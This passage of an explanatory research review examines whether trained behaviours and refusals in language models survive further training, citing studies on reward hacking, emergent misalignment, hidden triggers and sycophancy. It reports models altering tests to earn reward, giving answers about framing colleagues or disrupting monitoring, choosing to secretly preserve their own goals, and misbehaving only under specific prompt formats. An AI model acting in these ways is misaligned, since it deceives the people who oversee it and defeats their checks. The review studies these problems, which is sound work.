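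None of these measurements shows a change of mechanism. Work on persona features identifies an internal cause of misaligned answers, but not how suddenly it takes effect. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes a stronger claim that Turner and colleagues made in 2025. They fine-tuned models through a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the weights, and found that directions for misalignment formed within a narrow window of steps. The transition appeared in both the weights and the models' behavior.

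*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports no reproducible transition in the models' representations that predicted when misalignment would begin. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once. With lengths equalized, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A sharp internal transition therefore does not seem to be a general feature of emergent misalignment, though it may occur in some setups.

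### Reward hacking learned and lost

A model reward hacks when it earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for instance by altering the tests meant to check its code. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tracked this behavior at every step of 325 training runs with two sizes of Qwen3. They defined its onset as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

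A model that hacked more often at the start did not always reach this point sooner, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times. Ordering the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. Recording every step removes the uncertainty from checkpoint spacing, but the 50% cutoff is still arbitrary, and it marks when the change happened without measuring how steep it was.

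Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that leaves out the network's weights. For each problem, it tracks the shares of correct, hacking and other attempts. It samples attempts at random, updates the shares based on the results, and lets success on one problem affect behavior on others. This is close to the replicator calculation, with chance and shared learning added. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the median onset for new training setups of the larger model with an average error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each setup. The simulator's success suggests that hacking can become dominant through ordinary reinforcement, without a switch of mechanism, though a switch could still have happened inside the models.

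In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which reward hacking on coding tasks led to broader misalignment. They used open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. Some models learned about the possible hacks from their prompts, and others from about 70,000 synthetic documents.

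All four models learned to hack in most of the runs with prompts. With documents alone, the Olmo models learned to hack, but the GPT-OSS models did not. Misalignment was much less consistent, even between runs that differed only in their random seed. After learning from the documents, one version of Olmo 7B gave misaligned responses 65% of the time on a test about framing a colleague, while another did so 39% of the time. On a test about disrupting a monitoring system, the first version gave misaligned responses 4% of the time and the second 10%.

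These results give little information about when misalignment began. Golechha and colleagues tested several checkpoints of one run, but for each of the others they tested only one, picked by hand from just after hacking peaked. They tracked the hacking rate throughout training, and in one Olmo 32B run the model learned to hack and then lost the behavior. In several long runs, for reasons they do not know, the reward collapsed to almost zero and the model then learned to hack again, more robustly than before.

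A model whose reward is near zero is failing at the task altogether, so the collapse affected more than hacking. Hacking may have remained dormant, or the model may have learned it again because the loophole still earned a reward. Golechha and colleagues examined only outputs and rewards. To distinguish between these explanations, they would need to compare how quickly the model resumed hacking with how quickly a control model learned to hack after a similar collapse, having never hacked before.

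## Does a disposition last because it was learned early or because training still supports it?

A language model may decline to forge doctor's notes at the end of training because it learned to do so early and nothing has changed the habit since, or because refusals kept appearing in the training data and renewed the habit. Developers rely on one-time shaping if they train a behavior once and then stop, and on continued reinforcement if they keep training it. The refusal rate can be the same in both cases, but leaving refusals out of the next round of training is safe only in the first case.

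### What acts on a behavior once its training signal stops

When training no longer includes requests for forged notes, gradient descent won't repair the model's refusals if they start to fail. Weight decay and interference from learning other things can weaken the refusals, but the absence of the requests doesn't change any weights by itself.

Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation*, propose an account of the interference. A model represents more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so the directions of different concepts have to overlap slightly. If concept *i* has direction *f_i* and strength *a_i*, a later layer that measures activity along *f_i* gets

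*a_i* + Σ_{j≠i} *a_j* (*f_i* · *f_j*)

The sum is interference from other concepts. Suppose a request for an ordinary formal letter activates "formal letter" at strength 2 and "deception" at 0. If the two concepts overlap by 0.05, the layer measures 0.1 for deception, which is harmless, but if they overlap by 0.6, it measures 1.2 and the model might refuse. In this theory, varied pretraining text keeps the overlaps small because few concepts occur together. Narrow fine-tuning activates the same few concepts in nearly every example and merges their directions, which disturbs answers on unrelated subjects. The theory assumes an idealized network in which each concept has its own row of weights.

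### The half-life of an unsupported weight

The effect of weight decay is easier to calculate. At each step it multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. If no gradient acts on the weight, its value after *t* steps is

*w_t* = *w_0*(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ *w_0* e^(−ηλt)

The weight has halved when e^(−ηλt) = ½, so its half-life is ln 2/(ηλ), or about 0.69/(ηλ) steps.

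| Setting | Learning rate | Weight decay | Half-life in steps | Left after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues' grokking networks | 0.001 | 1 | 700 | 0.005% |
| Pretraining (illustrative) | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 23,000 | 74% |
| Fine-tuning (illustrative) | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 700,000 | 99% |

Weight decay can therefore completely erase a mechanism that training no longer supports from a toy network in a run of ordinary length, but 1,000 steps of fine-tuning at the last row's settings would shrink it by only 0.1%. Weight decay is very unlikely to be the reason Llama 2 7B Chat lost its refusals after training on ten examples of obedience. If a disposition disappears from a grokking network after training stops supporting it, the cause may be the strong weight decay used in such experiments, and the result may be a poor guide to the effects of brief fine-tuning.

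The formula assumes that the decay acts directly on the weights, as in the common optimizer AdamW, and that the learning rate is constant. Most training schedules lower the learning rate over time, which also slows the decay. The formula also assumes that no other task uses the weight. If one does, that task's gradient helps maintain it. Developers often freeze the original weights and fine-tune only a small adapter. In that case the original weights don't decay, and decay in the adapter pulls the model back toward its original behavior.

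A behavior can fade faster or slower than the weights that produce it. If the output depends on the product of two shrinking weights, it halves in half the time each weight takes. A choice between two responses may not change at all for a while. Suppose an unsupported circuit adds 8 to the logit for refusing, while the rest of the network makes the logit for complying 1 higher than the logit for refusing. The model keeps refusing until the circuit's contribution falls below 1, which takes three half-lives, or about 2,100 steps in the toy network and 2.1 million in the fine-tuned model. The refusal rate would look stable for nearly all of that time.

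### How much support is enough?

Support need not be all or nothing. Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, analyze a pattern that appears in training with probability *p* at each step. Each appearance closes a share *r* of the gap between the pattern's current strength and its full strength, and decay removes a share *d* at every step. On average, the strength settles at this fraction of its full value:

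(1 − *d*)*rp* / [*d* + (1 − *d*)*rp*]

With *d* = 0.001, as in the grokking networks, and an invented *r* of 0.2, the results are:

| How often the pattern appears | Long-run strength |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| Once in 2,000 steps | 9% |
| Once in 200 steps | 50% |
| Once in 20 steps | 91% |

The formula does not include the pattern's starting strength, so in this model learning something early has no lasting effect and only continued exposure matters.

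Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of timing in a small network that learned 512 associations. Every run used the same 153,600 training examples, but extra practice on some of the associations came early, late or evenly throughout. The decay was severe, at 1.2% per step, so a 600-step run lasted about ten half-lives. With early practice, the network retained 23% of the practiced associations and 47% of the others. With late practice, it retained 99.5% of the practiced associations and none of the others. Without decay, the timing made very little difference to the practiced associations.

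The practiced associations also appeared in the rest of the data, so they kept some support even under the early schedule. As decay increased, the exposure needed to retain an association rose roughly with the cube of the decay rate, whereas the formula predicts a proportional rise. The experiment supports the general idea of a threshold but not the exact numbers in the table.

### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues tested what happens to a general rule when fewer training examples support it. They trained a one-layer transformer on all 12,769 pairs in the addition table modulo 113 until it answered every pair correctly. Then they continued training on only a small part of the table, where every answer still agreed with the rule.

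When the remaining set was well below the critical size, the network kept perfect accuracy on it, but its accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed to nearly zero. Memorizing is more efficient with so few examples. As the theory of circuit efficiency predicts, the drop occurred over a narrow range of dataset sizes, and the final accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. The strength should still affect how long the collapse takes. Varma and colleagues found similar collapses in other arithmetic and permutation tasks.

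Near the threshold, networks that had already learned the rule kept about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach that level. The comparison relies on a single run from scratch, but it suggests that keeping a rule takes less data than learning it. With much less data, networks lost the rule even if they had already learned it.

Ungrokking shows that correct examples can fail to protect a disposition if there are too few of them. A developer who keeps the same fifty refusals in every round of training might end up with a model that still declines those fifty requests and little else. This may not happen in language models, because a disposition such as refusal may need smaller weights than storing fifty answers, and weight decay at fine-tuning settings may be too slow to complete the change.

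### Lasting marks of early training

Other experiments suggest that what a network learns first can limit it permanently. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a childhood cataract by training image networks on blurred photographs. They then trained the networks on sharp images for 160 more epochs, the same number that an unimpaired network received. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high as normal. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began late in training.

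The kind of early training also mattered. Networks recovered fully from a period of training on upside-down images or shuffled labels. With blurred images, the early layers learned from input that had no fine detail, while shuffled labels mainly affected how the last layer assigned answers. Refusing seems more like assigning an answer than detecting a basic visual feature, so these results give little reason to expect that a disposition to refuse will be permanent if it is learned early. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same sensitivity to early deficits in much simpler networks, and the effect grew with depth.

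Later work found that the damage is largely reversible. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the blur experiment but reset the learning rate to its initial value when the sharp images began, which almost closed the gap. In the original schedule the learning rate fell by 3% per epoch, so after 100 epochs of blur the network's learning steps were about one-twentieth of their initial size. The smaller steps can't be the whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues also saw critical periods with a constant learning rate. But Pawlak's result shows that an early disposition can look permanent because later training is too weak to change it.

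Language models show a related effect. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) pretrained models on ordinary text and then trained them on Python code. Pretraining helped when there was little code, but with more than 100 million characters of code, the smallest models (about a million weights) did worse than models trained only on code. They called this ossification and did not test whether different training settings would remove it.

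Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured the effect in more than 450 runs, using models with up to a billion weights. The loss that training could still remove fell as a power of the amount of new data, and each tenfold increase in earlier training lowered the exponent by the same amount. To illustrate with made-up exponents, doubling the new data would remove 13% of that loss if the exponent were 0.2, but 7% if it were 0.1. The formula implies that less-trained models will eventually overtake more heavily trained ones, but Liew and Kato did not clearly observe this.

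Ossification shows that early training can make later learning harder, but not that any particular early behavior survives. The speech models that switched languages are more informative on this point, because they lost a behavior completely but kept a trace of it in the form of a relearning advantage. This trace stopped shrinking after about 15,000 updates in the new language. Plantinga and colleagues did not lower the learning rate late in training, so weak updates cannot explain why it lasted. When they exchanged groups of layers with models never trained on the first language, exchanging the earliest layers reduced the advantage the most.

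One suggestion is that the early layers resist change because later layers depend on them. If so, early learning and continued support partly overlap as explanations. For example, a basic sound detector learned from German is also useful for French, so training in French continues to support it, while knowledge of German words doesn't help with French and disappears. By this reasoning, an early disposition would last if the network's other abilities came to rely on the same mechanism, even if the original examples never appeared again.

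### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

How much a model forgets when it learns a new task also depends on whether it learns by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates given answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used both methods to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model math, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks. Among models that had become equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less.

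*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. Its tests of forgetting included two safety benchmarks, so the comparison covers refusals as well as skills. Lowering the learning rate for supervised fine-tuning from 0.0001 to 0.00001 reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new task, even with more training.

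Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how much training changes the model's outputs. They measured this change on prompts from the new task, using the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after training. In a toy experiment, a network was shown images of digits and had to answer with any digit of the same parity. If the network already tends to call a 4 an 8, learning to answer "8" requires a smaller change than learning to answer "2". Reinforcement learning tends to find solutions that require small changes because it starts from answers the network already gives. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy experiment and 71% in the language models.

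Supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers the network learns from, not from the use of rewards. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing one part of the method at a time. Removing the explicit penalty on divergence usually made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch, but answers written only by the original model were not enough.

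The source of the training answers can change the result. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model and a Gemma model both learned to imitate answers from a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot far more, while the fine-tuned Qwen model beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on one test of unfamiliar questions.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, identified the attention heads that a Qwen model used for chemistry questions before and after further training on science questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit still included 52% of the original heads. After additional reinforcement learning, it included 68%. However, each circuit contained about half of all the heads in the model, so random sets of the same sizes would include about 46% and 51% of the original heads. The overlap after supervised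 fine-tuning was therefore only slightly above chance.

Their reinforcement learning run began from the fine-tuned model, so the higher figure suggests that some heads returned to the circuit. The reinforcement learning model also had the larger KL divergence, but this does not necessarily contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on the old tasks rather than the new one. Their study covers one model and one subject, so it is only early evidence that reinforcement learning preserves mechanisms as well as scores.

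### Replay and protected neurons

Developers can also keep supporting an old behavior by replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a model that gives an old kind of response with probability β and a new kind otherwise. Training adjusts a number φ that determines β, and φ changes at the rate

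(share of training examples that the model attributes to the old kind) − β

If all the examples are new and the two kinds are easy to tell apart, the first term is close to zero. The rate is then negative while β is above zero, so the old response fades even though no example penalizes it directly. If a fifth of the examples are old, the rate reaches zero when β is also a fifth, and the old response persists. This calculation applies when both responses compete for the same prompt. When the old behavior belongs to different prompts, it can fade only through changes to shared weights.

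Replay supports only what the replayed examples cover. Chen, Zhu and Wang point out that a replay set is orders of magnitude smaller than the pretraining data, so it leaves many rare concepts without support. A disposition that matters only in unusual situations could easily be left without support too.

Behaviors can also survive without replay if later learning doesn't change the weights they depend on. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) studied this for memorized text. In ordinary training, a model learns a repeated passage when it appears and partly forgets it while learning from other passages. Ghosal and colleagues gave each repeated passage its own set of neurons and switched them off for all other text. The memorized material accumulated in these neurons because gradients from other text no longer reached them. In language models with up to 1.7 billion weights,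 removing these neurons eliminated more than half of the models' advantage on repeated passages.

A refusal mechanism that activates only for rare, dangerous requests might have similar protection, although weight decay could still shrink it. But Ghosal and colleagues built the separation into their models. In ordinary models, they found that memorized natural text was difficult to remove without harming general language ability, which suggests that memorization and general ability rely on many of the same components.

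### What happens when the mechanism is replaced

The evidence suggests different predictions for a reorganization, depending on what the training data contain while it happens. For the model that declines to forge doctor's notes, they are:

| Later training | What a new mechanism must do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Support continues: varied refusals remain in the data | Decline the kinds of request in the data | The model still declines those, but may answer other kinds differently |
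| Support stops: such requests no longer appear | Nothing in particular | Refusals last only if the new mechanism reuses the old one's parts or leaves the old one strong enough |
| Opposition: the model earns reward for writing the notes | Write the notes | Refusals disappear for the requests in training, with or without a new mechanism |

Ungrokking is an example of the first case. A memorizing circuit replaced the rule but still had to give the right answers to the remaining examples. A behavior can be lost despite continued support if keeping it carries too large a penalty, as the corrupted labels in the addition experiments showed. Training can also favor a mechanism without adding any examples of a behavior, as when an exact match in the prompt preserved in-context learning.

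The second case depends most on the details of training. With strong weight decay and a long run, a disposition that training no longer supports should fade even without a reorganization. With brief fine-tuning, the old mechanism may remain almost intact, so the main danger is that a new mechanism outweighs it. The disposition would then be dormant, and researchers might recover it by weakening the new mechanism.

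Learning a behavior early protects it least when later training opposes it, because every relevant example pushes against it. The model might still refuse requests unlike those in the new data. Developers can create this opposition unintentionally. If they train the model on data that contains no forged notes but reward it for following every instruction, the training doesn't support refusals, and it also teaches a general habit of compliance that competes with them.

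## Do values and refusals trained into language models survive later training?

Several recent studies trained values or refusals into a language model, trained it further, and tested what was left. Most did not check whether the network switched mechanisms, so they are only indirect evidence of how reorganization affects a disposition. A behavior may have faded in these studies because of ordinary interference, or lasted because the network never reorganized.

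### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data still affects a model after developers turn it into an assistant. They trained versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. For some versions they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well or badly. Every version then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then training on pairs of better and worse answers.

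Each test question offered two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly preserve the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The prompt described the model only as an AI before post-training, but as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" afterwards, so part of the difference between the columns comes from the prompt.

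| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Positive documents added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Positive documents added only in midtraining | 6% | 14% |
| Positive documents added only in the last 1% of training | 1% | 9% |
| Negative documents added throughout | 51% | 21% |
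| Negative documents added only in midtraining | 67% | 42% |
| Negative documents added only in the last 1% of training | 74% | 43% |

The gap between 9% and 34% is good evidence of a lasting effect, because the control model was trained on ordinary web text without the extra documents. The gap was almost as large on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents (7% and 31%). But post-training did little to counter these dispositions, since its safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception, power-seeking and resisting shutdown.

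Introducing positive documents early gave no consistent advantage. Adding them only in the last 1% of training worked as well as adding them throughout, and used about a tenth as much synthetic text.

The effect of the negative documents is harder to explain. The model trained on them throughout ended up less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary web text, at 21% compared with 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. However, this model's misalignment had already dropped substantially before post-training, in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of negative documents in its data had not changed. Each version had only one training run, so chance may also have contributed.

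The positive documents had a lasting effect on the kinds of choice they described, but they did not make the models' good behavior robust in general. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four developed emergent misalignment, and no pretraining mix made a model consistently more resistant. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models on a test of traits such as narcissism.

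### When should safety data start?

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data was introduced. They trained four models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, starting with text filtered to remove harmful passages. Three of the models also received safety data, beginning after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. This data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, requests paired with refusals, and harmful text with a special tag inserted. The fourth model had only the filtered text. All four then received the same instruction training, which included refusals, followed by one round of fine-tuning on grade-school math.

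The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest before the math training, and the model that started at about 20% was the safest after it. Another method, SafeBeam, writes several continuations at once and drops those the model predicts are most likely to lead to the harmful-content tag. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best both before and after the math training, except in a test with adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimized to make a model comply. In that test, starting at 20% or 60% worked better.

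The difference is probably because SafeBeam relies on the model's ability to recognize harmful text, while ordinary sampling also depends on how the model responds after recognizing it. Probes of the models' internal activity support this. They separated harmful from harmless text more cleanly the earlier the safety data started, especially when the data included the tags. Sam and colleagues suggest that refusals last longer if the model has already formed general concepts to attach them to, but they did not test this.

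Models that started training on safety data earlier also received more of it in total. The amount can't explain everything, because more data did not always make a model safer. A bigger limitation is that every model given safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the experiment can't show whether refusals taught only at the beginning would have survived the rest of pretraining.

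### Do models drift back toward pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behavior they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a way of compressing text. A passage that the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so a passage with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as shortening the code.

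Suppose one model has to compress a huge pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and a little new data. Its capacity is limited, so it saves the most bits by fitting the largest dataset well. Ji and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the new data lengthen the code for each older dataset roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in how well the model fits it. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force. If pretraining used 1 trillion tokens and alignment used 100 million (both invented sizes), the ratio would be 10,000. New data that raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.0001 would raise the loss on the alignment data by about 1.

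The theorem's weak point is that it describes a model fitted to all three datasets together. Actual fine-tuning doesn't include the pretraining text, which can affect the outcome only through the weights learned from it. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation.

To test whether fine-tuned models are pulled back toward pretraining, researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and had each one answer a set of prompts. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier one on the later one's. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721. The earlier answers may also have been easier to predict, which would lower the loss without any pull toward pretraining.

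Second, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, but declined faster and ended up less safe than the others. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. These results are harder to dismiss, since a higher starting point alone would not make a model finish lower. However, the unsafe examples directly opposed the disposition, so the experiment doesn't show that a model drifts back when later training is about something else.

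Tice and colleagues tested that case by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models mostly kept the level of misalignment they had after post-training and did not return to their pretraining levels.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, found that fine-tuning could move a model back toward its pretrained state, depending on the training examples. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen by the size of the weight change each would produce. They measured how often attacks got the model to comply with harmful requests, and the KL divergence from the original pretrained model, where a lower value means more similar outputs.

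| Model | Examples chosen | Successful attacks | KL divergence from pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | Not given |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Medium weight changes | 5.8% | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Largest weight changes | 18.4% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (before fine-tuning) | 3.2% | Not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medium weight changes | 4.9% | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest weight changes | 15.1% | 0.51 |

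The examples that changed the weights most were mostly questions with very short answers, unlike chat models' usual long replies. Learning to answer briefly may have weakened the overall chat style, including refusals, without anything specifically pulling the model back toward its pretrained state. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these examples moved the weights back toward their pretrained values, and found only a modest tendency, confined to the last layer. Elasticity therefore seems to be a risk in some kinds of further training, not a general law.

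### Which stage sets a model's expressed values?

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed during the two main stages of post-training. At many checkpoints, they asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Another language model then judged each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

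Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, made its answers more supportive. Each change matched the dataset, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers mainly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so they can set a model's values without intending to.

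The next stage, preference optimization, trains a model to favor the better of two answers. With two standard datasets, Bhatia and colleagues reported little further change, though one method still raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. They attributed the general stability to the data. The two answers in a pair usually took the same position and differed in style, so training the model to favor one did little to change its position.

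To check this, they generated pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the preferred answers were the supportive ones, the outcome on immigration depended on the algorithm:

| Method | How it works | Change in probability of support |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving far from the original model | 0.00 |
| SimPO | Raises the preferred answer above the other by a fixed margin | +0.15 |
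| DPO | Raises the preferred answer relative to the original model's probabilities | +0.53 |

When the preferred answers contradicted the fine-tuned model's existing position, DPO shifted the model only partway toward them. The values set by fine-tuning therefore lasted mainly because later training seldom opposed them, and partly because some algorithms limit how much a model can change. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which Josh Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern in the safety behavior of Google's Gemini.

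Differences in the post-training data may explain why this result seems to conflict with the lasting effect of pretraining in Tice and colleagues' models. WildChat and Alpaca contained many answers on the topics that Bhatia and colleagues tested, while Tice and colleagues' post-training data contained little about the choices in their test. Bhatia and colleagues also did not vary the pretraining data, so their results don't rule out some lasting effect of pretraining.

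### Refusals after training for reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers usually train them on worked solutions or reward them for correct results, and this training may not include harmful requests. Researchers would need to compare the same model before and after reasoning training to measure its effect on refusals. The results below mostly compare reasoning models with and without extra safety training, so they show that refusals are weak but not how much of the weakness reasoning training caused.

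*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models without extra safety training often give harmful answers and seldom refuse harmless requests. It attributes both to a habit of solving whatever problem the prompt contains. If so, later training may leave the habit of refusing intact but add a problem-solving habit that competes with it.

Refusals can return after fairly simple training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a method that restores them by training on short, standard refusals, but this substantially weakens reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs the reasoning model to write its own refusals, filters them with a second model, and trains the original model on those that remain. This preserved reasoning better than training on another model's refusals, which is similar to Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that models forget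 less when they learn from answers close to their own.

Any model that follows instructions can refuse when told to, even if it never had a disposition to refuse. Refusals produced by an instruction therefore don't show on their own that the disposition was dormant. Testing for that would again take a comparison with a model that never learned to refuse.

Restored refusals can also be too broad. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that the R2D method greatly increased refusals of harmful requests, but often made models refuse many harmless ones.

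*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) comes closest to examining the mechanism. When the researchers fixed the chain of thought, the model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less, so the written reasoning helps determine that choice. In a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence alone could determine the choice for some prompts. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the choice developed more gradually. A single direction in the internal activity also captured refusal less well than in ordinary chat models, and removing it noticeably damaged other abilities. Reasoning models may therefore refuse by a different mechanism, but a comparison of different models can't show that one mechanism replaced another during training.

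### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A bad disposition can also persist after developers try to remove it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it became broadly misaligned, then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers to the usual test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, almost disappeared. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to answer in a Python template, which resembled the original coding data, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high.

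That rate was still only 0.41%, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, so some of the disposition had survived, but it was far from intact. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, describe the misalignment as remaining intact on such prompts. That description fits another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments better, in which they mixed the insecure code with ordinary conversations from the start:

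| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

These models learned from the beginning to behave differently in different contexts, so they never had a general disposition for later training to remove. The mixed training therefore shows how easily ordinary tests can miss a disposition. The two-stage training is better evidence about whether dispositions survive.

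A harmless topic can trigger misaligned answers. After training on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

Some attempts to prevent bad behavior also create triggers for it. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem expected, so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without that instruction but nearly always did with it. Some did so even when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Training on answers the model had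 written itself reduced this kind of conditional behavior in some models but did not reliably eliminate it.

The earlier definition ties a disposition to a class of inputs, so the status of the misalignment in the two-stage experiment depends on which questions are considered. It is mostly dormant across all questions, since a changed prompt brings some of it back, but still weakly active across questions in a coding format. Developers who test only ordinary questions would conclude that it was lost.

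A model can also keep its old beliefs after it is trained to give new answers. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3.6-27B on false answers in subjects such as math and cooking. The model then gave false answers when it answered in its own words, but it still assigned more probability to the true answers when choosing from a list. In another experiment, they taught the model one false fact at a time and used a probe to measure how strongly it still represented the true one. The more strongly it did, the more misaligned it became on unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 after excluding one outlier fact.

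Training on text that described a coherent world in which the false fact was true weakened the model's old belief more than training it simply to assert the fact, and produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The two kinds of text also differed in wording, so the surviving belief may not be the only cause of the difference in misalignment. But these results suggest that old learning that survives after a model learns a new behavior may influence what the model does elsewhere.

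### When consistency training strengthens a bad disposition

Later training can also strengthen a disposition even if developers add no new examples of it. Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers when a question is repeated or reworded. It often uses the model's own answers as training data, so it may reinforce bad habits the model already has.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on 108 models that they had deliberately given one of four flaws. The direction of the effect depended on the flaw. The two most effective methods for each flaw reduced reward hacking in 80% of runs and emergent misalignment in about 75%. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, usually got worse, decreasing in only 12 to 42% of runs depending on the method. These figures count how often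 a flaw decreased, not by how much.

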